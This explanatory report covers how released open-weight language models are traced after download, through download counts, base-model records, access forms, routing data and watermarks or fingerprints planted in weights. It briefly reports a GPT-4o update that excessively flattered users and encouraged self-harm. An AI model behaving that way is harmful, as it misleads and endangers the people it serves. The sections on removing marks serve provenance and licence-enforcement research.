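# Tracing and attributing downstream uses of released AI model weights

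## What happens to model weights after release

Tracing the downstream use of a released AI model means finding out who has built on it and for what purpose. The developer releases the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. A language model multiplies by these weights in a long series of multiplications and additions that turns a piece of text into a probability for each possible next word. A mid-sized model has several billion weights, and running it requires only those weights and a fairly short program that does the arithmetic.

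Some developers keep model weights on their own servers and let customers send prompts, while others release the weights for download. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) describe a gradient from models that nobody outside the company can use to models that anyone can download under various licences. A downloadable model is called open-weight, even if its licence restricts what people may do with it. Such models are rarely fully open source. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) lists sixteen notable open releases, none of which includes the account of the training data that the standard definition of open source AI requires.

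Open-weight models are now close to the best closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates that on 3 December 2026 the strongest open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind the best publicly available closed models. The strongest American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months. In Mozilla's 2026 survey, 79% of developers used open models. In August, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, had open weights.

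### Hosted and downloaded models

With a hosted model, every prompt and reply passes through the developer's computers, so the developer has an account for each customer and can log what the customer asks. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that this lets the developer check who its customers are, watch for misuse and enforce its rules. The developer can also withdraw a model. OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, then restored the old version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm.

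OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b for download. It could delete the download page, but existing copies would keep working. A downloaded model runs on whatever machine the user chooses, requires no account with the developer, and sends the developer no usage data. Many people who use open-weight models lack suitable hardware and rent access from a hosting company, which then has the account records and logs instead of the developer.

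### One model on its way into a product

An invented example illustrates the losses. A company named Northfield releases Larch, a language model with eight billion weights, under a licence that requires anyone who builds on it to credit Larch and forbids its use for surveillance. One weight, somewhere in the middle of the model, is 0.0312. The example follows both that number and the file that contains it.

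An engineer at a small insurance-software firm downloads Larch from Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. Her copy is identical to the original, so anyone with the file could identify it immediately by its checksum (a short code computed from the whole file). Hugging Face's servers handle the request, so Northfield probably sees only its download count rise by one, unless it made people register first. If she passes the file to a colleague on a disk, neither Hugging Face nor Northfield learns of it.

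She then fine-tunes Larch by continuing its training on forty thousand old claims letters. The weights all shift a little, and 0.0312 becomes 0.0315. The checksum can no longer link her model to Larch, because changing a single bit produces a different code. Another method, which uses less computation, leaves Larch's weights fixed and trains a small add-on called an adapter. An adapter works only with the weights it was trained on, so anyone who publishes one has a practical reason to name the base model, the released model from which the new one comes.

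Fine-tuning can leave a written trace of the parent model. Most models come with a small text file, config.json, that lists details such as the number of layers and the size of the vocabulary. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the file of a public chatbot called rockchatbot, and its first line still contains the name of a Microsoft model, DialoGPT-small. The loading software needs the dimensions in the file but not this name, so anyone who has the file can change the name and the model will still load. If a firm keeps its fine-tuned model private, outsiders can't read the file at all. If it publishes the model on Hugging Face, it can fill in a field for the parent model, but *modelDNA* (2026) describes parentage on the site as "almost entirely on the honor system", and Ajibode and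 colleagues found that uploaders leave more than half of the fields for licence and method of reuse empty.

Next she finds another firm's fine-tuned version of Larch that writes good Portuguese, and merges it with hers. Merging combines the weights of several models into one, most simply by averaging. If the other model has 0.0305 at our position and she mixes the two 60 to 40, the new weight is 0.6 × 0.0315 + 0.4 × 0.0305 = 0.0311. The result has two parents, perhaps with two different licences, so any record with room for only one parent is now incomplete. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026) describes a real case, linking Nvidia's Eagle2.5-8B by merging to a Google image model and to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is itself a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B.

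The merged model is still too large for an ordinary office computer. She could prune it by deleting weights or whole components that contribute little, but she quantizes it instead, storing each weight with fewer bits. Eight billion weights take up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each, and about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. In a typical 4-bit format, a block of neighbouring weights shares a scale, and each weight is stored as a small whole number. Multiplying that number by the scale gives roughly the original weight. With a scale of 0.005, our 0.0311 is stored as 6, which the program reads back as 0.030.

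After three alterations, then, the number is still close to the 0.0312 that Northfield published. A model trained separately would have some unrelated number in that place. One such match means nothing, but a resemblance across billions of positions is very hard to explain by chance, and tests of descent that read the weights build on it. (An owner who wants to hide the resemblance can rearrange the numbers without changing what the model does. Some tests withstand this and others fail.)

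Quantization preserves a model's weights better than the labels that record its origin. Quantized copies usually circulate in the GGUF format. Its specification, Debian's *gguf.md*, provides fields for the model's name, its author, the person who quantized it and each of its parents, but it only recommends them and requires only technical fields such as the model's architecture. Some developers now sign their weights cryptographically so that users can check that a file comes from them, but the signature covers the original file, and a third party usually makes the quantized one. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most downloaded GGUF repositories to see whether an outsider could rebuild the file exactly from its declared source and so confirm its origin. None of the repositories recorded enough information to do this. For four of them, Liu and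 Tsai worked out the missing settings and reproduced seven of eight files bit for bit, so better records would have solved most of the problem.

Renaming a model takes one command. A tool that Debian documents copies a GGUF file, gives the copy a new name and description, and can remove any other field. Our engineer calls her model ClaimDesk 2 and removes the other fields. No label now connects it to Larch, although its weights are unchanged.

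Finally, the firm puts ClaimDesk 2 behind a chat window in software that it sells to insurers. A claims handler types a question and reads the answer, but never sees the model's files. The firm knows which model it is running and can log every conversation. Its cloud provider knows only that a certain customer rents certain machines, and Northfield knows nothing about the deployment. An outsider can still observe the model's habits of phrasing, characteristic mistakes and odd replies to odd prompts, some of which ClaimDesk 2 has inherited from Larch.

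### Derivatives, distilled models and levels of access

Fine-tuned, merged, pruned and quantized models are all derivatives because they are made by altering released weights. Distillation instead trains a model to imitate another model's answers. A competitor could, for example, send ClaimDesk 2 two hundred thousand questions and train its own model on the replies. The new model may sound much like ClaimDesk 2, but no weights are copied. Where Larch has the weight 0.0312, the competitor's model has whatever value its own training produced. Ajibode and colleagues count distillation as a method of reuse alongside fine-tuning and merging, which is reasonable if the question is whose work a model benefits from, but tracing requires keeping distilled models separate from derivatives. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, tested a comparison of weights on small networks and on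 versions of GPT-2, an old and small language model, and every true descendant scored higher than every distilled or unrelated model. Such a test, by design, does not detect distillation. If the competitor had started from a downloaded Qwen model and trained it on ClaimDesk's replies, the test would correctly trace the model to Qwen, which might surprise people because its style would suggest Larch.

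Thakur and Khoury's method needs white-box access, which means that the investigator can read the suspect model's weights. This is easy if the model is on Hugging Face, but otherwise it requires the owner's consent, a leak or a legal order. With black-box access, the investigator can only send prompts and read the replies, as any ClaimDesk customer could. Some services offer an intermediate level of access by also returning the probabilities that the model assigns to words. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) uses these probabilities. Fine-tuning makes a model rate its training text as more probable, and the method relies on later descendants inheriting part of that increase. It doesn't work on a service that returns only text. The level of access depends on how the operator deploys the model, so the products that outsiders most want to examine tend to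 allow the least access.

### Three questions of attribution

Attributing a use to a released model can mean identifying which base model the system comes from, who operates it, or what the operator uses it for.

Proving which model a system descends from does not reveal who runs it or for what purpose. Suppose an investigator proves that ClaimDesk 2 descends from Larch. A debt collector may be using an identical copy of the file to write threats, and examining the weights could not show which of the two businesses a copy came from. Fine-tuning sometimes hints at the purpose (forty thousand claims letters suggest claims), but a model run as released gives no such hint. Similarly, if a police force announces that it uses a language model to sort surveillance footage, the operator and purpose are public but the model's origin is not, so Northfield still cannot tell whether anyone has broken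 its licence.

*Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) describes two cases that show the difference between tracing a model's origin and identifying the people who use it. In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a large model to Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French company Mistral, confirmed that it was an internal Mistral model leaked by an employee of a business partner. This established where the weights came from but did not identify the people who had downloaded them in the meantime. Later that year, a team released a model named Llama3-V under the team's own name but did not credit the model it was based on, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. After public criticism, the team acknowledged this and withdrew Llama3-V.

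Different parties need different information about how a released model is used. A developer enforcing a licence needs to know at least the base model and the operator, and also the purpose if the licence bans certain uses. Governments with security concerns care most about operator and purpose, for instance whether a foreign army has adopted a domestic model or which domestic firms depend on a foreign one. In the United States, a House investigation took up the use of released models in 2026. In a brief on the worldwide spread of Chinese models, Meinhardt and colleagues urge policymakers to base their measures on detailed knowledge of how the models are actually deployed, but acknowledge that no central source of data has the full picture.

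A buyer is in the opposite position, knowing the vendor and the intended use but not the base model. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* gives the example of a company that pays an outside vendor to fine-tune a particular model and wants to check that the vendor used it and that later updates still descend from it. The answer matters for safety as well as for money, because fine-tuned models inherit weaknesses from their base model. Hostile prompts tuned on the base model work better on them than prompts tuned on unrelated models. Buyers can also be misled about a model's origin. In September 2024 a model named Reflection-70B drew attention as a breakthrough in fine-tuning until, as *modelDNA* recounts, volunteers compared its weights with those of other models and the claims did not hold up. One proposed remedy is an AI bill of materials, which lists the models,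 data and software inside a product, but whoever writes it has to know the base model.

Researchers who measure adoption can often use a rough count of descendant models, even if it doesn't identify who operates them. Developers seem to have the strongest motive to trace their models, yet they publish little about doing so. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports of ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025, including those of Alibaba, Google and OpenAI, and found that none mentioned a technique for establishing provenance. Some of the companies may use such techniques without writing about them.

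## What repositories and hosting companies record

Most public figures on the use of open-weight models come from Hugging Face, which hosted 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026. The site counts downloads, provides a field where uploaders can name the parent model, and lets publishers require users to complete a form before accessing files. Research on adoption relies heavily on these records. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which tracks the popularity of open models, takes its primary data from the site's public counts of downloads and derivatives.

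### How Hugging Face counts a download

According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the site measures a model's downloads by counting requests for one designated file, by default config.json, because a model can consist of dozens of files and counting each one would inflate the total. Every request for that file adds one to the count, including a HEAD request, which retrieves a file's details without its contents. A program that only checks whether its stored copy is up to date can therefore be counted as a download.

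The method also misses real downloads. A reply in the forum thread *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing zero?* explains that a repository without a recognised file shows zero even if people have fetched the weights. A program that fetches only the weights also adds nothing to the count. However, copying a whole GGUF repository can count as several downloads. Publishers can also raise the count from their own software. Software Mansion's *triggerHuggingFaceDownloadCounter()* documents a function that adds to the counter when a file comes from one of the company's own repositories. The company may only want to register real downloads that the standard rule misses, but the function shows how easily a program can raise the count. The thread *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* discusses all-time totals that fell from one day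 to the next, and nobody outside Hugging Face can tell whether this is a correction or a bug.

Anyone can read the download totals on a model's page. Hugging Face also offers paying publishers a daily count for each repository, which includes repeat downloads by the same user. As an add-on to its Enterprise Plus plan, it exports an anonymized log of individual requests. Northfield could therefore buy a better estimate of how many people downloaded Larch, but it would not learn their names.

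Hugging Face has access to more download data than it shares. Its *Datasets Download Stats* describes grouping dataset requests by IP address, so the servers handle those addresses. Hugging Face gives an organisation's administrators an overview of how many bytes each member downloaded and when the last download took place, but the overview does not include which models they downloaded.

### The Chinese share of downloads

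Much of the political interest in these counts concerns China, whose share depends heavily on the counting method. In its spring report on open source AI, Hugging Face (2026) put Chinese models at 41% of the past year's downloads, ahead of American ones. The figure was widely repeated, and *Hugging Face CEO* (Stan, 2026) still reported it in August, when the company's chief executive argued that American laboratories were working in isolation from one another.

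Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), several of whom work at Hugging Face, arrived at a much lower number in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, using the company's internal download history from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per model per day and left out models with fewer than 200 downloads in total. They also counted only downloads made within a year of a model's creation, to limit the effect of software that keeps downloading old models automatically. For example, vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, downloads a small Meta model called OPT-125M as part of its tests, although hardly anyone uses that model.

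One study found that models from China accounted for 17.1% of downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025, and models from the United States for 15.8%. Unaffiliated individuals accounted for 33.8% and international or online communities for 23.8%, so more than half of the downloads went to models without a national label. Excluding those models, China's share is about 40%.

For 2025, The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* gives public counts of 2.7 billion downloads (44.2%) for Chinese models and 1.7 billion (27.9%) for American models. These figures come from the same research project but include repeat downloads. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025), in *Chinese developers account for over 45% of top open-model public downloads*, explain that a user may download a model again to reuse it, or many times just to make it look popular. Chinese models have 58% more downloads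 than American models in the public counts, but only 8% more in the cleaned ones. The periods don't match exactly, but repeat downloads probably explain much of the difference.

The cleaned counts are better evidence of how many people showed interest in a model, but they are not counts of use. A revised version of *Economies of Open Intelligence* states that downloads do not directly measure deployment, revenue or requests to a model.

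Figures can also change as people repeat them. Longpre and colleagues combined the 200 most downloaded models from each of 265 weeks into a list of 2,875 different models, which accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. Hugging Face's spring report attributes the same 49.6% to 200 models, apparently by mistake.

### Why a download is not a use

Suppose that five kinds of user download Larch in June. A software project downloads it 400 times a day in automated tests. A retailer runs it on 50 servers, each of which downloads a new copy twice a day. Five hundred hobbyists download it once each, a bank downloads it once to an internal store for its staff, and a chat service downloads it once to its own machines. For simplicity, assume that Hugging Face recognises all requests from one organisation as coming from the same user.

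| User | Requests in June | After removing same-day repeats | People served |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Software project | 12,000 | 30 | 0 |
| Retailer | 3,000 | 30 | 200 |
| Hobbyists | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Bank | 1 | 1 | 300 |
| Chat service | 1 | 1 | 2,000,000 |
| Total | 15,502 | 562 | 2,001,000 |

The automated tests make up 77% of the raw count but serve no users. Removing repeat downloads cuts the total by 96%, but hobbyists then make up 89% of what remains. The chat service serves almost everyone who uses Larch, yet it adds only one download to each count. It downloads nothing in July because it already has the file, while its two million customers continue to use the model. If the retailer also starts keeping a local copy, Larch's downloads will fall sharply even though nobody has stopped using it.

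Both kinds of local copy are common. JFrog's *How to download private/gated models from Artifactory using HuggingFace Repositories* explains how a company can put its own repository between its staff and Hugging Face. Exoscale, a cloud company, imports a model once, when a customer sets it up, and then runs it from the stored copy.

Airbnb told congressional investigators that it runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Chinese models help the company handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and one of its Qwen models summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. A handful of downloads could be enough for all of this. Airbnb and the delivery company DoorDash said they had paid nothing to any Chinese developer, so payment records would not reveal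 this use either. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which published the investigation with the Select Committee on China, concluded that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely but that much of this use is "hard to track".

### The base-model field and the family tree

The base-model field on a Hugging Face model page is the public record that comes closest to showing which model another was derived from. The uploader fills it in, but *modelDNA* points out that the field is optional and that the site does not verify it. Other users can propose a correction, and Hugging Face once organised volunteers to fill in missing entries.

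More than 60% of the models on the site document no parent. *modelDNA* takes this figure from Horwitz and colleagues, who mapped the site's family relations for the Model Atlas and had to inspect the largest groups of connected models by hand to supply missing values. Some of these models have no parent because they were trained from scratch, and many uploaders presumably just skip the field, so the figure doesn't show how many are hiding a parent. It also doesn't count fields that are filled in incorrectly. Finding those would require comparing the completed fields with other evidence, such as the weights themselves.

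Hugging Face and outside researchers build family trees by following these entries from child to parent. Longpre and colleagues follow the links from each downloaded model until they reach one with no known parent, and credit the downloads to that base model's author and country. If our engineer publishes her fine-tuned Larch, its downloads count for Northfield only if she fills in the field; otherwise they count for her own firm. Missing entries make base-model developers look less influential than they are.

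Merged models cause another problem, because the method follows only the first parent listed on a page. Nvidia's Eagle2.5-8B, which descends from both a Google model and an Alibaba model, could count toward either the American or the Chinese total, depending on which parent is listed first. This may be a reasonable simplification for national statistics, but tracing also requires the parents that the method ignores.

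The well-known counts of Qwen derivatives rely on the same field. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, reported in March 2026 that more than 100,000 models on Hugging Face derived from Alibaba's Qwen. Hugging Face's spring report gave more than 113,000 for the same month, or over 200,000 including every model with a Qwen tag. By summer the number had reached 151,448, according to a Hugging Face report that Constellation Research quotes, and about 180 to 210 new repositories were appearing each day. Google's models had 82,506 derivatives.

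According to Luong's notes to a related ranking, its counts of derivatives include fine-tuned models, adapters, merges, quantized copies and models fine-tuned from other fine-tuned models, as long as someone has uploaded them to Hugging Face. A hobbyist who publishes Qwen at five levels of compression can therefore add five derivatives without changing what the model does in any important way, while Airbnb's customised Qwen models add none if the company keeps them private. The third-largest source of derivatives in the summer report is Unsloth, an account that mostly quantizes other developers' models or prepares them for fine-tuning.

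Derivative counts are good evidence that many people find Qwen convenient to work with. Their fairly steady growth of 180 to 210 repositories a day over seven months also suggests that interest doesn't depend only on new releases. But an investigator looking for businesses that run Qwen would get a list of accounts that publish models, which is a different population. Even a simple count of models depends on what is included. Luong reports that Epoch AI's database contained 337 Chinese open models by the end of 2025, while the Chinese government had claimed 1,509 that July, and she warns that counting fine-tuned variants separately can greatly inflate such totals.

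### Access forms

Some publishers require people to request access before downloading a model. Hugging Face calls such models gated. By default, applicants share their username and email address with the publisher, who can ask for more information. The publisher can download a list from Hugging Face that gives each applicant's username, full name and email address, along with the date and outcome of the request. The public cannot see this list.

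A gate can open automatically as soon as the applicant submits the form, in which case it records applicants without screening them. Other publishers review requests by hand. Meta tells applicants for its Llama models on Hugging Face that it reviews their information and may take a few days. Hugging Face generally stays out of these decisions, according to a reply in the forum thread *Unable to access Llama 3.3 despite attaining it through Llama.com*. The thread concerned a user whom Meta had approved on its own site but who could not get access on Hugging Face.

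An access form can record both who is using a model and why, unlike a download count or a family tree. In *Request for reconsideration of gated model access*, a public appeal, the user hallowheart asks Meta to reverse its refusal of access to two image models. The user gives their affiliation as the Harbin Institute of Technology and their purpose as non-commercial research on robotic manipulation. Most publishers learn less than this about their models' users, but these details are self-reported, and a publisher that wanted to verify them would have to contact the university or ask for documents.

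Even a form filled in honestly records only the first download. If Northfield gates Larch, its list will include our engineer but not the colleague she gives the disk to or the insurers who buy ClaimDesk 2. A company can import the model through one employee's account, and Exoscale requires only an access token from a user with permission to read the files. Anyone with a copy can also upload it elsewhere without a gate. The form is therefore most useful to a publisher that wants to contact its known users, for example about a security flaw, and least useful for identifying someone who wants to stay off the list.

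### Hosting companies and routing services

A company that runs open-weight models for others can observe much more of their use than a repository can. It has account records and possibly logs, and it can measure how much text each customer sends and receives. It also stores the weights of any fine-tuned models that customers bring. Hosts usually keep all this confidential. If a customer is a software firm with thousands of clients of its own, the host does not know who the end users are.

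Routing services publish more. OpenRouter can count requests directly, instead of relying on downloads, because they pass through its service. According to its figures, which Mozilla reproduces, Google's models led in weekly requests for 51 weeks until DeepSeek overtook them on 3 August 2026. Eight of that month's ten most used models, measured in tokens (the word fragments that models process), were open-weight, and Chinese developers built seven of those eight. Token counts give more weight than request counts to uses such as programming, because a programming agent can consume as many tokens in one task as a customer-service bot does in hundreds of short replies.

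OpenRouter's customers are not typical, however. Longpre and colleagues considered using its data but decided against it, because the selection of models and users is limited and the figures favour models that developers can't easily reach elsewhere. The data also leaves out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Google or run models on their own machines. The figure from Vercel, a service for building and running websites, is less dramatic. Long Yue reports in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*, an article for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, that open models handled nearly a third of Vercel's AI requests in June 2026. Both figures can be right, since each describes one company's customers.

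In August the payments company Stripe agreed to buy OpenRouter. If the purchase goes through, one company could hold records of both the models a business calls and the payments it receives. That could make it easier to connect a model with an operator, though only for traffic that passes through OpenRouter.

Models that run on a company's own servers usually leave no record with anyone outside it, unless a server has been left open to the internet. Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, normally accepts requests only from the machine it is installed on. If the owner opens it to the network without protection, strangers can request a list of its models, and researchers can find such servers by scanning large ranges of internet addresses. The list shows the names the owner gave the files, so ClaimDesk 2 would appear under that name rather than as Larch. The server's address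 often leads only to a cloud company or an internet provider. Scans are also biased toward owners who configure their servers carelessly, so a bank with a competent security team should not appear in them.

### Surveys and the "80% of startups" estimate

Asking people which models they use avoids some of these problems, but "use" can mean anything from trying a model for an afternoon to building it into a finished product. Mozilla's survey of developers found that open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. DoorDash told the congressional investigators that its engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers, and that it had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families on which it had spent at least $5,000 each in computing and operating costs.

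Luong also cites a rough estimate, attributed to a partner at the large venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, that 80% of American startups build on Chinese models. The companies such an investor hears from are not a random sample of American startups, though the investor may have a good sense of what they use. They want money from a technology investor, and they may be more inclined than other startups to adapt a model themselves.

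The 80% estimate also depends on which startups it covers. If it covers only those that build on open-weight models, and a quarter of all startups do, then only 20% of all startups use Chinese models. Luong cites no survey that would show which group the estimate describes, and even a precise percentage would not show which companies use the models.

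## Identifying marks put into weights before release

Download counts and family trees depend on records that other people keep, but a developer can also mark the weights before publishing them so that it can recognise copies later. Researchers call such a mark an embedded fingerprint or a watermark, but they use the terms inconsistently. Xu and colleagues count planted marks as fingerprints, while *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses that word only for features that a model has without deliberate marking.

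A mark sends no signal back to the developer, so Northfield would still have to find a suspicious model and test it. A match would show only that the model descends from Larch. That can be enough if the suspect is a public chat service, because the operator's name is on the website. The developer also has to act early because, as Xu and colleagues point out, marking a base model does not mark derivatives people have already made from it.

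### Signatures in the parameters

The oldest method writes a string of bits into the weights themselves. Xu and colleagues credit it to Uchida and colleagues, who introduced it in 2017 for image-recognition networks. The owner picks a layer and a secret list of multipliers for each bit. To read a bit, the owner multiplies the layer's weights by that bit's multipliers and adds up the results. A positive sum stands for 1 and a negative sum for 0. During training, a small penalty pushes each sum towards the sign that matches its bit.

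For example, three weights of 0.03, −0.02 and 0.01 might have secret multipliers of 1, 2 and −1. The sum is 0.03 − 0.04 − 0.01 = −0.02, which is read as a 0 because it is negative. If the signature has a 1 in this position, training might move the second weight to −0.005, which makes the sum +0.01. A real layer has many thousands of weights, so each needs to move very little. An unrelated model matches each bit about half the time, so it would match a full 64-bit signature about once in 18 quintillion tries.

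Reading this signature requires white-box access, so Northfield could not check for it in ClaimDesk 2, which it could reach only through a chat window. Masrani, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Language Model Watermarking via High Entropy Passthrough Layers*, put the mark in the parameters but read it through prompts. They insert extra layers into a finished model and train them to pass their input on unchanged. If a prompt contains a secret key, however, the layers make every word in the vocabulary about equally likely to come next, so the model produces a string of unrelated words.

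To check for the mark, the owner sends the same prompt with and without the key and compares the entropy of the replies. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probabilities over possible next words. If the key raises the entropy by more than a set amount, the owner counts it as a match. If the service doesn't return probabilities, the owner can estimate the entropy from repeated replies.

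On Llama 2 with seven billion weights, the key worked in every test, and false positives stayed between 0.2% and 1.5%. These false positives appear to be cases where a wrong key triggered a marked model, not cases where the test flagged an unrelated model. The mark also lowered the model's score on a reading test from 58% to between 43% and 48%, a drop few developers would accept in a product.

Masrani and colleagues also fine-tuned marked versions of BERT, a small older model, on seven sets of classification tasks. The key still worked in 96% to 97% of tests on average, with false positives between 2% and 5%. Deliberate attempts to remove the mark had mixed results. After one attempt on GPT-2, the version with a single extra layer reacted to the right key 88% of the time and to wrong keys 86% of the time, so the test could no longer reliably identify the model. A version with five extra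 layers still reacted to the right key 95% of the time and almost never to a wrong one, but the attempt cut its accuracy on a word-prediction test from 24% to 7%.

### A different copy for each recipient

A developer that shares a model with a few partners may want to know which partner's copy has leaked. It can give each partner a model that behaves the same but stores its weights in a different order. Suppose two units inside a network produce 3 and 5, and the next layer multiplies them by 2 and 4 and adds the results, giving 2 × 3 + 4 × 5 = 26. If the developer swaps the two units and their multipliers, the sum becomes 4 × 5 + 2 × 3, which is still 26. A layer with thousands of units has an enormous number of possible orders, and each can identify a different recipient.

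The order of a model's units can identify who received a copy, but damage to part of that order could make one recipient's copy look like another's. In *Robust and Efficient Watermarking of Large Language Models Using Error Correction Codes*, Luan, Wei and colleagues reduce this risk with a Reed-Solomon code, which can recover data when part of it is damaged, as on a scratched CD. They give each recipient a number and use the code to turn it into a longer sequence of symbols. Each symbol determines the order of the units in one place in the model.

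The smallest model Luan and colleagues tested, Llama 3.2 with one billion weights, has 33 such places, and their settings allow for ten million recipients. Each place carries a scrambled version of the same number, so one intact place is enough to recover it, provided the owner can tell which of the others are damaged. The owner usually can, because only a tiny fraction of the possible orders are valid. They chose their settings so that damage to any one place would go unnoticed less than once in 10,000 times.

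To read the mark, the owner compares the suspect model's weights with the original and looks for the pairing of columns that minimizes the total difference. For a model with eight billion weights, marking a copy took about 5 seconds and reading the mark took 53 seconds. Marking requires no training and leaves the model almost unchanged, although rounding errors altered the most likely next word in about 1% of cases for most models and in nearly 8% for Google's Gemma 7B.

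Luan and colleagues tested the mark by putting six models through thirteen ordinary changes each, including quantization down to 2 bits, pruning of up to 70% of the weights, and fine-tuning on up to 100 million tokens. They recovered the identifier in all 78 cases, and only one place in one model was damaged. They also recovered every identifier in simulated removal attempts that stayed within the code's limits. Beyond those limits the owner can no longer recover the identifier, and they concede that a determined adversary can exceed them. None of the two million simulated attempts on each of two models turned one valid identifier into another, so an innocent partner is unlikely to be blamed.

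An employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked a marked copy of a Mistral model. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* quotes Arthur Mensch as calling the file "quantised (and watermarked)". Mistral had based the model on Meta's Llama 2, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. Mensch did not say what kind of mark it was or whether it had led the company to the customer. Even a perfect mark would identify only whose copy had leaked, not who leaked it, since a thief could have stolen the copy from an honest recipient.

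This method depends on a list of who received which copy, and a public release has no such list. Everyone who downloads Larch gets the same file, so our engineer and the debt collector would have the same identifier. Northfield could require registration and generate a separate copy for each applicant, but it would then have to store or produce a 16-gigabyte file for each. Users could no longer compare checksums to confirm that they have the genuine model. An adapter trained on one person's copy would not fit another's, and merging two people's models would average unrelated weights. This would remove much of the reason for publishing weights, and the identifier would still reveal only which account downloaded the file.

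### Secret questions and replies

For public releases, most recent methods involve training a model to give particular replies to secret questions. Anyone who can send prompts can run the test, so it also works on a product like ClaimDesk 2. *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, an LLM Fingerprinting Technique* (Russinovich, Cai and Salem, 2026) uses ten questions and a list of 256 short replies, such as "Sure" and "Without a doubt".

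Replies are assigned to questions by a cryptographic hash function, which turns any text into a fixed-length number that looks random, rather than by the owner. For each question, the function takes in that question, the other nine questions and the whole list of replies. The last byte of the result, a number from 0 to 255, determines the reply. If the owner changes a single question, all ten assignments change. The owner then trains the model on these pairs until it reliably gives the assigned replies. The training data also includes the model's own normal answers to other questions, so that it otherwise behaves as before.

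The questions can be random strings of tokens or unusual but sensible sentences. Random strings are easier for the model to memorise but also easier for an operator to notice. Operators often put standing instructions, called a system prompt, before every user's message, which can interfere with the test. When Russinovich and colleagues had not prepared a model for system prompts, telling it to answer like a pirate or to discuss only the weather made the test fail completely. Training with many different system prompts largely solved the problem. The random questions then kept more than 99% of their strength, and the sensible ones kept 83% on average.

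Quantization to 8 bits weakened the mark by less than 2.5%, but fine-tuning weakened it more. Russinovich and colleagues measured how many rounds of questioning were needed for a 99% chance of two correct replies. A chat version of Llama 3 that they fine-tuned on medical conversations needed between 1 and 25 rounds, depending on the system prompt and the type of question. The worst case, a base model fine-tuned to follow instructions, needed 270. When another model reworded every answer before the tester saw it, only two of the ten replies still matched.

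### How often an unrelated model matches

If every reply on the list is equally likely, an unrelated model has a 1/256 probability of matching on any one question and a 1/256³ probability, or about 1 in 16.8 million, of matching on three particular questions. There are 120 ways to choose three questions from ten, so the probability of matching on at least three of the ten is about 7 in a million.

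Russinovich and colleagues require only two matches out of ten. They assume a lower chance of a false match, 1 in 1,000 per question, based on tests of unmarked models, since a model can also give answers that aren't on the list. The table compares the two rules under both assumptions. Its last column shows the number of false matches expected from testing 2.9 million unrelated models, the number of repositories on Hugging Face.

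| Matches required | Chance per question | False positives per million models | False matches in 2.9 million |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 of 10 | 1 in 256 | 670 | 1,950 |
| 3 of 10 | 1 in 256 | 7 | 20 |
| 2 of 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 45 | 130 |
| 3 of 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.12 | 0.3 |

Checking a whole repository with a rule that is safe for one suspect can therefore lead to false accusations against many developers. Requiring a third match cuts these errors about a hundredfold or more, but it would have missed the model whose reworded answers matched only twice.

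All these figures assume that the ten matches are independent, meaning that matching one question doesn't make a match on another more likely. In practice, some models begin many of their answers with "Sure". The hash helps because it assigns replies without regard to such habits. But if it happens to assign "Sure" to three of the ten questions, every unrelated model with that habit could match all three, and the false positives would cluster. Northfield can guard against this by trying its questions on many unrelated models before release.

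Repeated questioning also raises the false positive rate, because an unrelated model gets more chances to give the right reply by accident. If that chance is 1 in 1,000 each time, 25 rounds would raise the false positive rate under the two-match rule from 0.0045% to about 2.4%. The real figure is probably smaller, since most of the unmarked models tested had much lower chance rates. A developer that needs many rounds to find its mark should still calculate the false positive rate for that number of rounds.

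### Thousands of keys

A set of ten questions is soon used up, because an operator can record and block the questions that a tester sends, and other operators can do the same once the questions become public. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, argue that a developer should assume in the worst case that testing a question once makes it useless. The loss is larger in Chain & Hash because the hash covers the whole set, so the owner has to reveal all ten questions to prove that one reply was the assigned one.

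Nasery and colleagues therefore looked for a way to plant many more keys. Earlier schemes with sensible questions used random words as replies, and training a model on hundreds of them made it worse at other tasks. Nasery and colleagues instead use replies that are plausible but slightly unusual. For each question, they rank the possible next words by probability, skip the top words that together account for 80%, and pick at random from the next three. Asked for the official language of Germany, a marked model might answer "Deutsch" instead of "German".

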